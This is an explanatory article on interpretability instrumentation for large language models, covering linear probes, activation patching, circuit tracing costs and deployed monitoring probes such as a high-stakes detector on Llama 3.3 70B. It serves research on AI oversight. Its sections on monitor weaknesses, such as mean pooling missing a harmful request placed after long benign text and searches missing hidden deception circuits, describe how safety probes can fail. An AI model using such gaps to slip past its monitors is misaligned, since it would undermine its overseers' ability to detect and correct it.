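# Why Interpretability Instrumentation Is Hard to Scale to Large Neural Networks

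## What a probe is, where it can be attached, and what has to be paid for

Interpretability research studies what happens inside a neural network, whereas ordinary testing examines only its outputs. Anyone who runs a large language model can easily copy out any number it computes on the way to an answer. But the model performs billions of arithmetic operations for every word or piece of a word, and nobody can inspect them all. A researcher who wants to monitor the model therefore has to decide which numbers to watch and how useful watching them would be. The most common tool is the probe, a small classifier that takes some of the model's internal numbers as input and outputs a judgement, such as whether a prompt is asking for help with a cyberattack.

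### One sentence through a small transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. The smallest version of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, is a convenient specimen. Give it the sentence "This movie was terrible". The model first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words (here there are four), and looks up a list of 768 numbers for each one. *VISIT* (2023), a paper on visualising the inner workings of GPT-2, describes the rest as a chain of blocks, usually called layers, that all take their input from the same running vectors and add their output back to them. There is one such vector per token, and its name is the residual stream. Small GPT-2 has 12 layers, and each makes two additions:

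*vector after the layer = vector before the layer + attention output + MLP output*

Attention moves information between tokens through several attention heads working in parallel. As *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) explains, each head assigns a weight to the current position and every earlier one, gathers information in proportion to those weights, and adds the result to the current residual stream. A head at "terrible" can bring in information from "movie", but not the reverse, because "terrible" comes later. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) block then processes each token separately. It expands the token's vector to a greater width, applies a nonlinear function and projects the result back to the original width. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's vector into a probability for every possible next token. One run from input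 to output is called a forward pass.

An activation is the list of numbers at one internal location. Each combination of layer and token position is a monitoring point, so 12 layers and four tokens give 48 monitoring points in the residual stream. That count excludes individual attention heads and the far more numerous connections between them.

Two facts about the architecture narrow the choice of where to attach a probe. First, the vector at each token depends only on that token and the ones before it, so a probe for negative sentiment will fail at "movie" in every layer, because the word that carries the sentiment comes later. Second, each layer adds its output to the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) unroll the layer equation in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, and show that the residual stream after layer 8, for example, equals the original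 token vector plus everything that the attention and MLP blocks of layers 1 to 8 have added (leaving aside some rescaling between layers). The residual stream is the usual place to attach a probe because a single reading there captures the combined output of all the earlier components, although the sum does not reveal which component contributed what.

### How a linear probe works

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced the technique for image classifiers. They compared probes to thermometers placed at many locations at once, which measure the model without influencing it. For a yes-or-no property the formula is

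*score = sigmoid(w·x + b)*

Here *x* is the activation, *w* is a list of weights of the same length, and *b* is a single number. The product *w·x* is the sum of each number in the activation times its weight. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), maps that total to a number between 0 and 1.

Bau Lab's *Tutorial*, a course page on interpretability methods, describes four steps for training a probe: running the model on labelled text and saving the activations, keeping the model's own weights frozen, adjusting *w* and *b* until the scores match the labels, and testing the result on examples held back from training. Training minimises cross-entropy, a penalty that grows as the score moves away from the correct label. Alain and Bengio point out that this problem is convex, so training cannot get stuck in a poor local solution.

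The arithmetic is easy to follow in a toy model with three-number activations. The blog Astral Codex Ten uses [0.8, 0, 0.35] as such a model's average activation on text about cats. Suppose text about bread gives [0.1, 0.9, 0.3], and the probe should output 1 for cats and 0 for bread. Training starts from *w* = [0, 0, 0] and *b* = 0, so both examples score 0.5, which is 0.5 too low for cats. The standard update, with a step size of 1, adds 0.5 times the cat activation to *w* and 0.5 to *b*, giving *w* = [0.4, 0, 0.175] and *b* = 0.5. Bread now scores 0.64, which is 0.64 too high, so the next update subtracts 0.64 times the bread activation from *w* and 0.64 from *b*. This gives *w* ≈ [0.34, −0.58, −0.02] and *b* ≈ −0.14. After these two steps, the probe correctly scores cats (0.53) above bread (0.35), and the second number in the activation has a large negative weight.

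After many more updates on many more examples, training might end at *w* = [5, −4, 2] and *b* = −2. Cats then score 0.94 and bread 0.01. A new text with activation [0.5, 0.3, 0.2] scores 0.43. Deployed probes use a threshold to decide whether a score is high enough to act on. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes a version for Google DeepMind's models. The probe takes one activation per token from a single middle layer, combines them into one score for the whole prompt (in the simplest case by averaging) and triggers a safeguard if the score passes the threshold.

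A high score means that the activation points along *w*, a direction in the space of activations, but not that the model uses the information. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) reports a classifier that uses activations from layer 12 of Meta's Llama-3-8B to separate true from false statements, with 94% accuracy on a test set of unambiguous cases. The model can still output a falsehood, because later layers may ignore the information or use it for something else. A probe can also detect a feature that merely accompanies the target. As a check, Barez and colleagues recommend training a second probe on the same activations with random labels and subtracting its accuracy from that of the first. If the difference is small, the first probe's accuracy may come from its own flexibility.

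### Reading, replacing and decomposing

A probe reads a model's activations without changing them. Because the model computes those activations anyway, the probe adds only a small calculation, which makes it suitable for monitoring a model in use. It needs a predefined target and labeled examples.

Activation patching changes an activation to test whether it affects the model's behaviour, which a probe alone cannot establish. A researcher runs the model on "This movie was wonderful" and saves an activation, then runs it on "This movie was terrible" with that one activation swapped in. If the output becomes more positive, the activation matters to the behaviour. Each location tested needs its own forward pass. Path patching tests a single connection between two components, and testing every connection takes even more passes because there are many more connections than components. Attribution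 patching uses gradients to estimate the effect at every location at once, which is faster but less accurate.

A sparse autoencoder is an auxiliary network that decomposes an activation into a combination of a few entries, called features, from a large learned dictionary. It is trained without labels to reconstruct the activation accurately, with a penalty for using many features at a time. The dictionary is several times wider than the activation. For a layer 4,096 numbers wide, an expansion factor of 8 gives 32,768 features, each of which ideally stands for one concept. The features are not named, and the dictionary covers only one location in the model.

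### Four costs

Running a linear probe takes very little **computing**. On a layer 4,096 numbers wide, the probe does about 4,096 multiplications per token, while the model does billions. Copying the activation out also takes little time. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) measured no detectable delay from capturing one layer of a 7-billion-parameter model on one input at a time. Preparing the probe takes more computing. According to *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026), most of that computing goes into generating the text from which activations are collected, and little into fitting the probes. Decomposition takes much more computing than preparing or running a probe. Barez and colleagues cite thousands of GPU-hours to train cross-layer transcoders, relatives of the sparse autoencoder that span many layers, on a model of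 9 billion parameters.

**Storage and engineering work** grow with every monitoring point a researcher keeps. The early layers of the image model Inception v3 have a few million features each, so the weights of a single probe on one of them took up a few gigabytes, more than the entire model. Alain and Bengio (2016) therefore kept only a random subset of the features. Language models have narrower layers but long inputs. *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (2026) saved one vector per layer for each of 4,614 mathematics answers from Qwen2.5-7B, which has 28 layers of width 3,584. At two bytes per number, that is about 0.93 gigabytes. Saving a vector for every token of 500-token answers would take about 460 gigabytes, for one small model and one dataset. Researchers also have to build the system that moves the data. In the *Relative Representations* experiments,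 once the activations were on disk, the slow step was loading them back into memory.

**Labelled data** is scarce for the things a monitor is supposed to catch, so most probe builders use another language model to write the examples. Checkervarty (2026), in *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, measured how many example conversations a probe needs before adding more stops helping. On Google's Gemma-3-27B-IT, probes for high-stakes situations levelled off at 110 to 170 examples, while probes for whether a reply follows the user's instruction needed 350 or more. For both concepts, around ten examples of any single kind of conversation brought half of the achievable improvement on that kind. Instruction probes needed more examples overall because each kind of conversation had to be covered separately, whereas a high-stakes probe trained on one kind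 worked almost perfectly on the others.

In Checkervarty's analysis, the concept and the type of conversation explained 42–45% of the variation in how much data a probe needed, while the model, generator and prompt together explained under 10%. If this holds for bigger models, the amount of labelled data needed will grow with the range of concepts and conversations a monitor has to cover, and hardly at all with the size of the network. That remains uncertain, because the evidence is one preprint on three concepts and four models, none above 27 billion parameters. Labelling also takes human work. Checkervarty checked 30–40% of the evaluation examples for two of the concepts by hand. *KA2L* (2026), which uses probes to choose training data, reports 25 GPU-hours of computing and calls that minimal compared with the labour of expert annotation.

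**Human reading time** is the time people spend interpreting an instrument's output. They have to read the conversations that a probe flags, work out what an unnamed feature responds to, or make sense of a diagram of interacting components. This is the least documented of the four. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* accounts for latency to a fraction of a percent but does not measure the effort of human review, and for that reason it does not claim a net benefit from deployment.

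These costs also arise at different times. Developers collect activations, fit a probe and train a sparse autoencoder once per model, and again whenever they change the model's weights enough to shift its activations. They can spread that expense over all later use. Existing labels may still be valid after such a change if they describe the text rather than the model's own conduct. The probe's multiplications run on every token for as long as the model is in service. The cost of human review grows with the number of alarms, so a probe that costs almost nothing to run can still be expensive if it raises many false ones.

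### Known targets and unnamed ones

A monitoring point is easier to choose when the researcher can say what the instrument is for. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, distinguish tasks that take a concept as input from tasks that produce one as output. In "Does this text mention dogs?" the concept is given, whereas the answer to "Which concepts predict that readers will click on a headline?" is itself a concept. That answer may be as familiar as surprise, but nobody could have specified it beforehand.

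When researchers know what a probe should detect, they can find the best place to attach it by training a probe at every layer, scoring each one on held-out examples and keeping the best, though this search may be long.

The argument for sparse autoencoders applies when there is no named target, and so no labels to score results against. Peng and colleagues accept that autoencoders do poorly on known targets. They cite a comparison on 113 classification tasks, in which classifiers built on an autoencoder's features did not beat classifiers built directly on the activations. They suggest, plausibly, that the reconstruction loses some of the information in the original activations. They defend autoencoders on the grounds that a dictionary of features, unlike a probe, can list concepts that nobody thought to label. The argument is sound, but researchers still have to work out where to look,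 now in the dictionary instead of the network. Peng and colleagues note that there are too many features for people to explain by hand, and that researchers now have language models write the descriptions.

Researchers can use test cases to measure how often a probe misses a known target, but a search for anything suspicious may find nothing simply because it stopped too early. Barez and colleagues give the example of a team that examines 30% of a model's computations and reports that the model has no deception circuit, even though one could be in the other 70%. They ask researchers to state how much they examined and to limit their claims to what they examined, for example by reporting that they found no such circuit among the connections with the top 10% of attribution scores.

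## Circuit tracing from GPT-2 to Chinchilla, and the number of paths to test

A team that reports how much of a model it has examined needs a total to compare against. In circuit research, which looks for the parts of a network responsible for one behaviour, that total could be the number of components, of connections between them, or of complete paths from input to output. These numbers grow at very different rates.

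### Counting components, edges and paths

Small GPT-2 has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads and one MLP block, for a total of 12 × 13 = 156 components. Because the residual stream connects them all, almost any two can interact. The 156 components form 156 × 155 / 2 = 12,090 pairs, and doubling the number of components roughly quadruples the number of pairs.

A path is a chain of such connections. In each layer, a signal can pass through one of the 12 heads or skip them all, which gives 13 options. It can then pass through the MLP or skip it, which doubles the number to 26. Across 12 layers, that makes 26^12, or about 10^17, paths through the model.

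Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model from DeepMind, has 80 layers with 64 attention heads each. The same arithmetic gives 5,200 components, about 13.5 million pairs, and 130^80, or about 10^169, paths. Compared with small GPT-2, Chinchilla has about 33 times as many components, 1,100 times as many pairs, and 10^152 times as many paths.

The pair count is only approximate. Heads in the same layer run in parallel and cannot feed each other, which rules out some pairs. But each head also takes three separate inputs from the residual stream, which are a query from the current token and keys and values from the tokens it attends to. The match between query and key sets the attention weight, and the value is the content the head passes on. An earlier component can influence any of the three inputs, so it can have three edges to the same head. *Query Circuits* (Wu and Barez, 2026) counts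 32,491 edges in small GPT-2. Counting three inputs per head, and adding the token embeddings as a source and the output as a destination, gives exactly that number. The same rule reproduces the paper's counts for two larger models, and the last row of the table applies it to Chinchilla.

| Model | Layers × heads | Components | Edges | Paths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 12 × 12 | 156 | 32,491 | 10^17 |
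| Llama-3-8B | 32 × 32 | 1,056 | 1,592,881 | 10^58 |
| GPT-2 XL | 48 × 25 | 1,248 | 2,235,025 | 10^82 |
| Chinchilla 70B | 80 × 64 | 5,200 | about 39.7 million | 10^169 |

GPT-2 XL has only 1.5 billion parameters but more edges than Llama-3-8B, because the number of edges depends on the number of layers and heads, not on layer width.

None of these figures includes token positions. The same head can matter at one token and not at another, so a careful study treats each position separately. On a 1,024-token prompt, Chinchilla's 5,200 components make 5.3 million pairs of component and position. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) splits the MLP blocks into individual neurons and counts 2.7 billion neuron positions for a prompt of that length.

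Instead of testing 10^17 paths one by one, researchers test edges, keep the important ones and trace the paths through those. Even then they cannot search for the best possible circuit, because any subset of edges is a candidate and GPT-2 small has 2^32,491 subsets. Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, notes that this search is known to be intractable. All the methods below are shortcuts that score edges or components individually.

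### Testing edges one at a time

A common practice task is indirect object identification. In an example from Wu and Barez, Amy and Laura get a snack and Laura decides to give it to someone, so the next word should be "Amy". A corrupted version replaces the second "Laura" with "Nicholas", so the text no longer indicates which of the two women receives the snack. The researcher also needs a metric *L* for the behaviour, such as the model's raw score (its logit) for "Amy" minus its logit for "Laura".

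Activation patching then measures the effect of an edge as

*effect = L(original sentence, with the edge's value taken from the corrupted run) − L(original sentence)*

To patch only the edge from component A to component B, the researcher changes A's contribution to B's input and leaves A's output unchanged everywhere else. This is simple in a transformer because B's input is a sum that includes A's output. The researcher subtracts A's output on the original sentence from that sum and adds A's output on the corrupted one.

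B now produces a different output, which changes the input to later components, so measuring *L* requires running the model again. Patching a hundred edges in the same run would save time but reveal only their joint effect. Wu and Barez point out that the individual effects do not add up to the joint effect.

*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) introduced ACDC, an algorithm that runs these tests systematically. The review *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) explains the procedure. ACDC treats the model as a graph and works backwards from the output. It patches each edge in turn and measures how much the model's output changes, usually with KL divergence, which measures the difference between two probability distributions and is zero when they are identical. If the change is smaller than a threshold, ACDC permanently deletes the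 edge and continues with the pruned graph. The remaining edges form the circuit.

According to the review, ACDC rediscovered complete circuits for indirect object identification and number comparison. The original paper makes the slightly weaker claim that ACDC recovered most of a circuit researchers had found by hand.

ACDC tests individual edges instead of an impossibly large number of paths, but the number of edges is still large. According to Wu and Barez, it needs two forward passes per edge. On GPT-2 Large, ACDC took about 18,000 seconds, or five hours, on an Nvidia A100 GPU to find the circuit for one sentence. GPT-2 Large has about 811,000 edges by the counting rule above, so each edge took roughly 22 milliseconds. Chinchilla has 49 times as many edges and about 90 times as many parameters. If the time for a forward pass grows in proportion to parameters, the same procedure would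 take around two and a half years of A100 time for one sentence. This extrapolation is crude, but no plausible correction would make the method practical for routine use.

### Estimating every edge at once

Attribution patching took under 10 seconds in the same comparison. It replaces the experiment on each edge with a prediction from calculus. Let *e* be the value on an edge in the original run and *e′* its value in the corrupted run. A first-order Taylor expansion treats *L* as a straight line near *e*:

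*L(e′) ≈ L(e) + (e′ − e) · ∂L/∂e*

The estimated effect is therefore the activation difference times the gradient, which is the rate at which *L* changes with the edge's value. If an edge's value would fall by 2 and *L* rises by 0.3 per unit, the estimate is −0.6.

Two forward passes, one on each sentence, give *e* and *e′* for all edges. One backward pass gives all the gradients, because backpropagation, the procedure used in training, starts at *L* and works back through the network, computing the gradient at each activation. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) used this method to score edges and kept those with the highest scores.

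The number of passes stays at three however many edges there are. Edges also share activation differences and gradients, because the difference depends only on the component that an edge leaves, and the gradient only on the input that it enters. In small GPT-2, 157 differences and 445 gradients are enough to compute all 32,491 scores. A larger model needs more of these multiplications, and each pass takes more compute, but it does not need extra passes. Syed and colleagues describe the compute ACDC needs as exponential in the number of components, which overstates the contrast, although it is still large. At a fixed number of passes per edge, the total number of passes grows with the square of the number of components.

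Syed and colleagues found that attribution patching's estimates correlated weakly with the true patching effects (R² = 0.27) on a small model trained to complete Python documentation, and overstated them by about a factor of two. The method still matched known circuits better than ACDC on two of three tasks. This is possible partly because choosing a circuit requires only ranking the edges, so a method can get the sizes of their effects wrong and still separate important edges from unimportant ones. The test is also imperfect, because people found the "correct" circuits by hand, and these may contain mistakes. Syed and colleagues suggest running attribution patching first and then ACDC on the edges that remain.

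### Where the estimate fails

A straight line is a poor approximation when a curve is flat at one end and steep in the middle, as the curve for attention weights often is. If only one key changes, the weight on that token is a sigmoid of its match score. Suppose the score falls from 6 in the original run to −2 in the corrupted run. The weight then falls from 0.998 to 0.12, a change of −0.88. But the slope at 6 is only about 0.0025, so the linear estimate is −8 × 0.0025 = −0.02, more than 40 times too small. Because the attention is saturated in the original run, attribution patching will rank an important query or key as unimportant.

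Cancellation causes a different error. A component can affect the output directly through the residual stream and indirectly by changing what later components do. Suppose the direct effect is +1.00 and the indirect effect is −0.90, for a total of 0.10. If the linear estimate overstates the indirect effect by 10%, at −0.99, the estimated total is 0.01.

Kramár and colleagues fixed both problems with a method called AtP\*. For queries and keys, it recalculates the attention weights exactly and uses the linear estimate only for the rest of the network. This takes less compute than two extra forward passes for all queries and keys together. To handle cancellation, AtP\* repeats the backward pass once per layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer, and averages the sizes of the resulting estimates. When it blocks the layer that carries the indirect effect, the direct effect of 1.00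 becomes visible. Chinchilla would need 80 more backward passes, far fewer than 39.7 million edge tests.

Kramár and colleagues worry much more about missed components than about false alarms. A researcher can expose a false alarm by patching the highest-ranked components one at a time, but a missed component stays at the bottom of the list, where nobody checks. So the team patches random subsets of the low-ranked components and calculates a statistical upper limit on the effect any of them could have. This partly meets Barez and colleagues' demand that researchers say how much they have examined. But the limit applies only to the chosen prompts and metric, and the experiments covered models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters.

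Integrated gradients address the straight-line problem by averaging the slope at several points between the corrupted and original inputs. In the saturated example, the average slope between −2 and 6 is about 0.11, and 0.11 × 8 gives the correct size of 0.88. The version for circuits, EAP-IG, takes its points between the two inputs' token embeddings, not between the values on each edge, so its answers are not exact. The compute it needs depends on the number of points. With 20 points, Wu and Barez took an average of 9.5 seconds to find and test a circuit in a 1-billion-parameter Llama model.

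Even with slopes measured at 1,000 points, EAP-IG did poorly at explaining the model's answer to a single exam question. Wu and Barez blame noisy gradients and the scoring of edges separately, which ignores how they work in combination. They reword the question nine times, build a circuit from each of the ten versions, and keep the one that best reproduces the model's behaviour on the original question. With 5,000 edges, 1.3% of the total, these circuits scored 0.6 on average, where 1 is a perfect match. Plain EAP-IG needed about 200,000 edges, more than half of the total, to do as well. Someone relying on it would have wrongly concluded that the computation was spread across most of the network.

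### What researchers found in Chinchilla

The best-known attempt to trace a circuit by hand in a large model predates most of these improvements. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) studied how Chinchilla answers multiple-choice questions. The study needed a large model because smaller ones could not do the task. The 7-billion-parameter version chose the right letter 26% of the time, about the same as guessing, while the 70-billion-parameter version chose it 68% of the time. The study covered only how Chinchilla turns a known answer into the letter A, B, C or D, not how it knows the answer.

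They avoided millions of patching runs by starting at the output. Since the components' outputs add up in the residual stream, one forward pass per question shows how much each component directly raises the correct letter's score. Averaged over 128 questions, 45 of the 5,200 components (32 attention heads and 13 MLP blocks) accounted for 80% of the positive direct effect. They then ran activation patching on just those 45. When they copied the activations of all 45 from one question into a run on another, Chinchilla mostly gave the letter that was correct for the first question.

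The "correct letter" heads were the most informative. They attend from the end of the prompt to the label of the right answer and raise that letter's logit. Lieberum and colleagues also found earlier heads that appear to collect information from the text of the right answer and pass it on.

Explaining what these heads compute proved harder. The team compressed the queries and keys of each correct letter head to three dimensions without loss of performance, and guessed that those dimensions encode a position in a list, such as "second item". Changing the punctuation or deleting the introduction made little difference, which fits that guess. But when they replaced A, B, C and D with random letters, the compressed version recovered only a third to a half of the loss. With the labels 1 to 4, Chinchilla itself did badly and the heads contributed almost nothing. So the heads use something like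 list position, mixed with something specific to the letters A to D. The two components with the largest direct effects had much smaller total effects, and the team had no satisfying explanation for this. Most of the circuit before the final steps remained unknown.

Lieberum and colleagues got the measurements to work on a 70-billion-parameter model, though one author had to redesign the software extensively. They produced only a partial account of the last steps of one narrow skill, and they call the work labour-intensive and ask for automation.

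### How consistent and specific circuits are

Automated methods now produce circuits quickly enough for researchers to compare thousands of them. Li and Subramani (*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, 2026) extracted circuits for 1,000 examples of each of six tasks, including addition, logic and science questions, in five models of 2 to 4 billion parameters. They tested whether the same parts recur across examples of a task, and whether those parts matter more for that task than for others.

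In circuits made of heads and MLP blocks, the same components did recur across examples. With EAP-IG, a median of 89% of each example's circuit consisted of components that appeared in at least half of the examples. But the circuits were not specific to their tasks, since disabling a task's own circuit reduced accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than disabling another task's circuit. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components, 14 of them MLP blocks, appeared in the circuits for all six tasks.

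Circuits made of individual neurons showed the opposite pattern. Disabling a task's own circuit did 29 points more damage than disabling another task's circuit, but only about 4% of each example's circuit recurred in at least half of the examples. Li and Subramani also tried features from sparse autoencoders on one model, and these behaved much like neurons.

This could mean that the methods are picking up general machinery that every task needs. The models may also really reuse the same parts for many tasks, which is efficient and might help them generalise. Li and Subramani take both possibilities seriously. Either way, someone who finds a circuit for deception made of heads and MLP blocks cannot assume that disabling it would affect only deception, or that activity in it indicates deception.

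Li and Subramani also ran a second attribution method, RelP, on the same tasks and models. They measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of components they share divided by the number that appear in either one. On average, EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task had an overlap of 0.23, while EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56. The choice of method therefore affected the circuit more than the choice of task did.

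### Choosing the behaviour and the contrast

Ranking edges by their estimated individual effects now takes little compute, at least for models of a few billion parameters. People still have to use judgement in the decisions before and after the ranking, and those decisions can change the result as much as the model does.

Researchers tracing a circuit must decide what counts as a single behaviour. Sun divided addition problems for Gemma-2-2B into 64 groups by the number of digits in each operand and computed edge scores for every group. The groups fell into about five families with different circuits. Problems with the longer number first were in a different family from those with the longer number second, and accuracy on the two orders sometimes differed by more than 20 percentage points. A single "addition circuit" for this model is therefore at best an average. The number of families also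 depends on how similar two circuits must be to count as the same. At a similarity threshold of 0.4 there was one family, and as the threshold approached 1 each of the 64 groups became its own family.

The choice of corrupted input also affects which circuit is found, because an edge gets a high score only if it carries something that differs between the original and corrupted prompts. For multiple-choice questions, Wu and Barez replaced the question with a generic request to pick the most likely answer, so their circuits show how the model relates the question to the options. An earlier benchmark kept the question and changed the labels from letters to numbers. According to Wu and Barez, the resulting circuits mostly show how the model matches labels. Both are legitimate circuits for answering the same question, so calling either one "the multiple-choice circuit" doesn't tell a reader which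 mechanism it describes.

*Beyond Patching* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method meant to work without corrupted prompts, which the paper describes as laborious to design and specific to each task. The method computes gradients on several paraphrases of the same prompt and looks for directions that the gradients share, on the theory that shared directions reflect the task and the rest reflects wording. On 12 tasks, it roughly matched or outperformed attribution patching. The experiments covered only GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M, so we don't yet know whether the method works on larger models. It still needs a named task, example prompts and a metric.

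That requirement limits what circuit tracing can contribute to oversight. Researchers can trace how a model completes a sentence about Amy and Laura because the sentence reliably produces the behaviour. If the concern is a form of deception that nobody has yet triggered, researchers have no original run to compare with a corrupted one and no *L* to differentiate, so they cannot use even a method that scores every edge in seconds.

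## Choosing the layer and the token: the high-stakes probe on Llama 3.3 70B

Finding a place for a probe is much easier than tracing a circuit. A probe requires no corrupted prompt, and there are few candidate locations. Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight language model from Meta, has 80 layers, so a researcher can try them all. The researcher also needs labelled text and a rule for turning the activations at many tokens into one score.

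In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) built a probe on Llama 3.3 70B to flag "high-stakes" conversations, in which the model's words or actions could have serious real-world consequences. These conversations include ordinary requests for medical or investment advice as well as attempts at crime.

### Training data from another model

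The team had OpenAI's GPT-4o write the training examples. When they asked it directly for high-stakes and low-stakes messages, the results relied too heavily on particular words, so they split the work into steps. GPT-4o first wrote pairs of situations that shared a topic and a cast of people but differed in what was at risk. In one pair, a class on a beach clean-up finds that a chemical plant is discharging waste into the sea, while another class loses interest in its compost project. GPT-4o then wrote messages that people in each situation might send, in four languages and a range of tones, lengths and styles.

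The team also had GPT-4o rate the stakes of each message from 1 to 10, along with its confidence, and dropped messages with middling stakes (4 to 7) or confidence below 8. They removed messages dominated by giveaway words such as "minor" or "trivial", which they found with a simple classifier based only on which words occur. About 8,000 messages remained. The word filter matters because training will use any direction that separates the labels, including one that only detects the word "minor". Even after this filtering, phrases such as "minor wound" sometimes lowered the probe's score in serious situations.

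### How a layer sweep works

To choose a layer, a researcher runs the model once on each labelled message and saves the residual stream at all 80 layers. The researcher then combines each message's token activations into one vector per layer, for example by averaging, and trains a separate probe on each layer. Finally, the researcher tests the probes on messages they were not trained on and keeps the layer whose probe scores best.

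McKenzie and colleagues compared layers by five-fold cross-validation, which splits the data into five parts and trains five probes, each on four parts and tested on the fifth. For 80 layers, that makes 400 small probes. Averaging each message's activations across its tokens before saving them reduces storage for the whole set to about 10 gigabytes. Saving the activations for every token would take about a terabyte if messages were 100 tokens long.

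Accuracy rose until layer 30 and then fell slowly. The published probe uses layer 31 because an earlier cross-validation had favoured it. The decline is gentle enough that one layer either way should make little difference. On two smaller models, the team tested only every fifth layer.

### Results on unfamiliar data

The team tested the probe on six datasets from other sources, including medical transcripts, doctor–patient dialogues and prompts written to provoke harmful answers. They measured performance by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen high-stakes conversation scores higher than a randomly chosen low-stakes one. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. If two high-stakes conversations score 0.9 and 0.4 and two low-stakes ones score 0.6 and 0.2, the high-stakes conversation scores higher in three of the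 four high-stakes/low-stakes pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75.

The probe's mean AUROC was 0.916. Asking Llama 3.3 70B directly whether each conversation was high-stakes gave 0.929 but took far more computation. Probes of the same design reached 0.913 on Gemma-3-27B and 0.887 on Llama-3.1-8B.

AUROC summarises the ranking over all thresholds, including ones that would raise far too many alarms. At a threshold that flags 1% of low-stakes conversations, the probe caught only 43% of the high-stakes ones, and the best language-model classifier caught 55%. If 100 of 10,000 conversations were high-stakes, the probe would catch 43 of them and raise 99 false alarms. McKenzie and colleagues conclude that the probe can serve as a first filter but should not directly trigger action on users.

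GPT-4o labelled both the training and test data, so the probe may have learned GPT-4o's criteria for high stakes. Human annotators mostly agreed with those labels, which makes this less worrying. On a mental-health dataset, the probe did worse than nearly all the language-model classifiers, and the team does not know why. Adding as few as 32 labelled examples from the deployment setting improved the probe considerably.

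### Sweeping several settings at once

The layer is only one of several settings, and the best layer may depend on the others. Wiryadi (2026), in *Activation Probes Surface Code-Security Signals that the Model's Output Misses*, searched over three together. The probes detect security flaws in Python functions, and the training data pairs each vulnerable function with its corrected version. For each of five models, Wiryadi varied:

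- the layer;
- the pooling method, which is the rule for combining tokens (mean, maximum, last token, or the maximum of a sliding-window average);
- the strength of L2 regularisation, a penalty on large weights that discourages the probe from fitting noise (three values).

If the search covered all 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B, it compared 32 × 4 × 3 = 384 combinations and trained 1,920 probes for that model alone. Wiryadi kept all the code from each project in the same part of the data, because otherwise a probe could score well by matching near-copies of functions in its training data. Wiryadi then tested the best combination for each model on 152 functions from projects not used in the search.

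| Model | Layer chosen | Pooling chosen | AUROC in cross-validation | AUROC on new projects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 11 | maximum | 0.841 | 0.846 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 21 | sliding window | 0.838 | 0.821 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 33B | 7 | maximum | 0.831 | 0.844 |
| Devstral-Small | 21 | maximum | 0.846 | 0.771 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17 | maximum | 0.846 | 0.787 |

The last column is the most reliable, because the highest of many noisy scores is usually high partly by luck. If 100 settings all had a true AUROC of 0.80, and each was measured with an independent random error of typically 0.03, the best would score about 0.875 on average but only about 0.80 on a fresh test. Real sweeps inflate the score less than this, because neighbouring layers have similar activations and therefore similar errors.

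In Wiryadi's results, the two models that tied for the highest cross-validation score dropped the most on new projects. This would be expected if they had scored highest by luck, but the evidence is weak. With 152 functions, an AUROC near 0.8 has a standard error of about 0.036, and two of the five models improved slightly. All five ended up with a regularisation value of 0.01, the smallest Wiryadi tried, so the best value may be smaller still.

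A harder test used 147 real vulnerabilities of types absent from the training data. The probes scored the vulnerable function above its corrected version in 61–67% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing. This result is modest, but when Wiryadi prompted the same models to judge the functions in writing, their answers were the same for both versions 72–97% of the time.

McKenzie and colleagues chose the high-stakes probe's layer on synthetic messages and measured performance on other datasets, so the choice of layer does not raise this problem. However, they chose the pooling method by its results on development data, where attention pooling came first. Softmax pooling did slightly better on the test data.

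### Combining the tokens

A probe produces a score at every token, but a monitor usually needs one score for the whole conversation. Averaging the token scores, the obvious rule, gives a harmful sentence little weight in a long, otherwise harmless text. McKenzie and colleagues saw scores fall when they put a request for instructions on harassing people after a request for a three-day Barcelona itinerary.

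Suppose a harmful request has four tokens that score 3, 4, 3 and 2, ordinary tokens score −1, and the monitor raises an alarm above 0. The table compares the request alone, the same request preceded by 96 ordinary tokens, and a harmless 100-token text in which the word "emergency" scores 4.

| Pooling method | Request alone | Request at the end of a long text | Harmless text with "emergency" |
|---|---|---|---|
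| Mean | 3.0 | −0.84 | −0.95 |
| Maximum | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Last token | 2.0 | 2.0 | −1.0 |
| Highest average of 4 neighbouring tokens | 3.0 | 3.0 | 0.25 |
| Attention | 3.0 | 2.4 | 2.0 |

The mean misses the request in the long text. The maximum catches it but gives the harmless text the same score, and each extra token adds another chance of a false alarm. The last token does well here only because the request comes at the end. Adding one more harmless sentence would lower the last-token score to −1, unless the model's attention had carried information about the request to later tokens. Among the methods that don't depend on the request's position, averaging over a short window separates the two long texts best, and a threshold slightly above 0.25 would classify all three cases correctly.

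Attention pooling uses two learned lists of weights. One gives each token its score, as in an ordinary probe, and the other determines how much that token counts:

*weight of token s = exp(q·x_s) / sum of exp(q·x) over all tokens*

*conversation score = sum of weight × (v·x_s) over all tokens*

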